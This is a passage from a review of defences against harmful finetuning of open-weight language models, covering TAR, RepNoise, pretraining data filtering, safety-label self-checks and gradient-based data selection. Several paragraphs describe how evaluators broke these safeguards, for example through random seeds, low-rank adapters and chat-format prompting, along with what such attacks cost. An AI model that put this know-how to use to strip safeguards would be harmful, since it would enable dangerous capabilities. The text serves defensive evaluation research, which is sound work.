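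Changing only the random order of the training examples was enough to break both defences. The RepNoise code had used the same order every time. With five random orders, the worst run was almost as harmful as an undefended model at two of the three learning rates tested. For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks. The TAR paper had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the most successful run of each passed 60 percent. The published results were within the range of the new ones, so they were probably honest measurements of runs that happened to favour the defender.

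Other small changes affected the results. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the papers' own training code with a widely used library, and when they changed how the learning rate varied during training. An early TAR model's accuracy rose from about 25 percent to over 45 percent, without any finetuning, when they asked the test questions in Llama's chat format and read the whole answer instead of looking only at the probabilities of the four answer letters.

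Averaging across attacks had hidden some of the weaknesses. Two of the 28 attacks on TAR used low-rank adapters, and both largely broke the defence, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 27 percent and two raise it to 65 percent, the average is still below 30 percent. But an attacker would use an adapter, which is also the cheapest way to finetune.

TAR seems to have worked largely by making the start of finetuning unstable. The first gradients were so large that they often damaged the model, and attacks that avoided this damage recovered most of the lost accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues chose their safety loss to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps, but the released model's defence still depended heavily on those steps.

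The test for hidden knowledge showed that both defences had made knowledge harder to reach without removing it. Finetuning the TAR model on the texts its designers had wanted it to remember restored much of its accuracy on the dangerous subject, and finetuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions.

A revised TAR model no longer gave away more answers in the chat format, but it became oversensitive to harmless biology questions and performed worse on a range of ordinary tasks. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused. A safeguard against one kind of dangerous knowledge can therefore weaken refusals on other subjects, and testing only the protected subject would miss this.

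### What later tests found

Qi and colleagues recommend that evaluators use several random seeds, well-tested training code and attacks designed for each defence, and report the worst result. Later work has taken up parts of this advice. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack instead of only before and after it. They multiply its safety score by its capability score at each test and combine the products over the whole run. A model that stays safe for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that becomes unsafe after 50, and a model that becomes useless scores low however safe it is.

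TAR came last of 11 models. It got about 92 percent of the dangerous biology questions wrong, for a safety score of 0.917, but its capability score was only 0.144. Random guessing among four options would get about 75 percent wrong, so TAR did worse than guessing. It had probably stopped giving valid answers to many questions, in which case its safety score was high more because the model was broken than because it lacked the knowledge.

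The ranking should be read with some caution. The top model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, had no special defence against tampering. A model can score well on safety because it had little knowledge of biology to begin with, even if its safeguards add nothing. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316, a negligible difference for tests with 100 questions each.

Defences against harmful finetuning have proved much less durable in outside tests than their designers claimed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, designers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last only several hundred finetuning steps when other researchers attack them. As of March 2026, the paper identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had tested harmful finetuning before release and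 published the results.

A defense that withstands finetuning may still fail under other changes to the model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that simpler methods raised defended models' rate of harmful answers from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent.

### Filtering dangerous material from pretraining data

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts related to biological threats.

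The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checks the rest and removes those it flags as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

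The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document the word search flags, which is over 8 percent of the data. Many of these documents are harmless biology texts, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on subjects outside biology. The filtered models scored close to chance on dangerous biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

O'Brien and colleagues then finetuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as models with the best defences added after pretraining. In the test for hidden knowledge, finetuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged but quickly broke one of the competing defences. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

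How much protection this gives depends on which part of an attack is expensive. The finetuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at around $200, which would stop almost nobody. Good training data is harder to get. The dataset used in the attack came from a project that cost over $200,000, including the test questions, and genuinely dangerous material would probably require more expertise to assemble. But if one attacker assembles it and shares the data or the finetuned model, other attackers won't have to.

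The experiment didn't measure harmful help directly. The models had no assistant training, and the test used multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts. A filtered model might still comply with a dangerous request but write a confident, useless answer, so its compliance rate could be high even though the danger is low.

Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to finetune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking knowledge may also be difficult to filter, because attacking and defending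 a computer require the same knowledge.

### When the knowledge comes back

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, much like unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous texts, made them worse at using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood finetuning and the abstracts used together.

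This loophole may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can often read it without the model's help. But experts are better than beginners at finding and understanding papers, and a model with expert knowledge might likewise be better at this than a model without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models.

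A model may also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this with an invented medical world in which drugs cause good or bad effects. The training data left out every sentence that named a bad effect and then a drug that could cause it, but included sentences that named a drug and then its side effects. After harmless finetuning, a small model trained on this data still answered 43 percent of requests for a way to cause harm, because it had learned to reverse the facts.

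Removing every mention of bad effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. The two were hard to separate in the invented world because a model that can warn people about side effects has the information needed to cause them. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, dangerous biology was separate enough from the rest of the data to be filtered out with little loss of other abilities.

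### Safety reflection during pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes keeping such information and training the model to check itself. A small classifier labels each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text as safe or unsafe. The label goes into the text after the passage, followed by a stop token if the passage is unsafe. The later assistant training uses the same format. When the finished model answers a question, it regularly labels its own text and stops if the label is "unsafe". The check can interrupt an answer that has already started badly, as deeper refusal training is meant to do.

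In tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned to write labels during pretraining gave harmful answers 0 percent of the time after finetuning on school mathematics and 7 percent of the time after finetuning on openly harmful examples. Two comparison models without this training did so more than 75 percent of the time after finetuning on the harmful examples. A version that learned to write labels only after pretraining quickly lost the habit as harmful finetuning continued, so learning it early seems to have made it last longer.

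But these results depend on the model's provider running the finetuning. The provider mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and added a marker to the prompt template that made the model begin with a safety label. Without these two measures, the rates rose to 20.75 percent after finetuning on mathematics and 79.5 percent after finetuning on the harmful examples. The method could be useful for a company's finetuning service, but for an open-weight model it offers almost no protection against somebody who wants to remove it.

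Self-checking also produces some false alarms. About 5 percent of the answers the model labelled unsafe were safe, compared with 2 percent for the version that learned the labels only after pretraining. But the model caught 91 percent of unsafe answers, while the other version caught 80 percent.

### Preventing accidental damage

Most people who finetune a model aren't trying to make it harmful. They control the data, the training settings and the prompt, but have no reason to search for choices that break the safeguards. Measures that an attacker could easily undo can therefore still work for these users.

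The easiest way to make safety training last is to change the prompt. Many developers put a safety prompt, a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, before every conversation. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends finetuning without the safety prompt and adding it back when people use the model, even though training then doesn't match actual use. In experiments with Llama 2-Chat, a Mistral model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this greatly reduced the rise in unsafe answers after finetuning on mathematics, medical or general data.

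This is probably because a model finetuned with the safety prompt learns to answer everything in its new style when that prompt is present. Finetuning without the prompt changes the prompt's link to refusals less. The extra marker in *Beyond Safe Data* relies on the same idea, since the finetuning used an ordinary template and the marker was added only afterwards. Neither measure helps if users can remove the prompt.

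Developers can also choose their training examples more carefully. Bach and colleagues found that examples with large gradients, which push the weights hardest, do the most damage to refusals. Many of these have very short answers, unlike the long ones a chat model normally writes. Their method first discards examples on which the model's prediction error is unusually high or low. It then calculates the size of the gradient for each of the others and keeps the fifth of the batch closest to the median. They tested the principle by finetuning two models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in different ways, then measuring how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded:

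| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Choosing examples with medium gradients cut the harmful rate by about half compared with random selection, though the rate still rose above its starting level. Examples with the smallest gradients kept it lower still, but the models learned less from them. After four tasks in sequence, Qwen3-4B had a harmful rate of 3 percent and an average task score of 56.3 with small gradients, compared with 6 percent and 58.1 with medium ones. A developer therefore has to decide how much performance on the new task to give up for safety. A finetuning service could select from its customers' data in the same way, which might also remove some harmless-looking examples that customers had chosen to weaken refusals.

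Mixing in safety examples is simpler and has worked well in several experiments. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rate near its original level, and ten safety examples repaired a model that harmless data had damaged. But a few examples may not outweigh deliberately harmful data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, the comparison models' finetuning data included about 30 examples from their own assistant training, which was only partly about safety. These models still gave harmful answers more than 75 percent of the time after the harmful training. The mix also needs harmless requests with proper answers, as in ordinary safety tuning.

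Developers who take these measures still need to test the finished model again. The test should use the prompt template and languages that users will use, and it should include harmless requests to catch needless refusals and unprompted harmful answers. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a 1 percent rate of harmful answers takes about 300 answers, none of them harmful.

The developer should also count failed attempts. A model with a true rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing that test by luck. If the developer finetunes ten such models with different random seeds, the chance that at least one passes and can be released is about 40 percent. Testing the chosen model again on new requests would catch most models that passed by luck.
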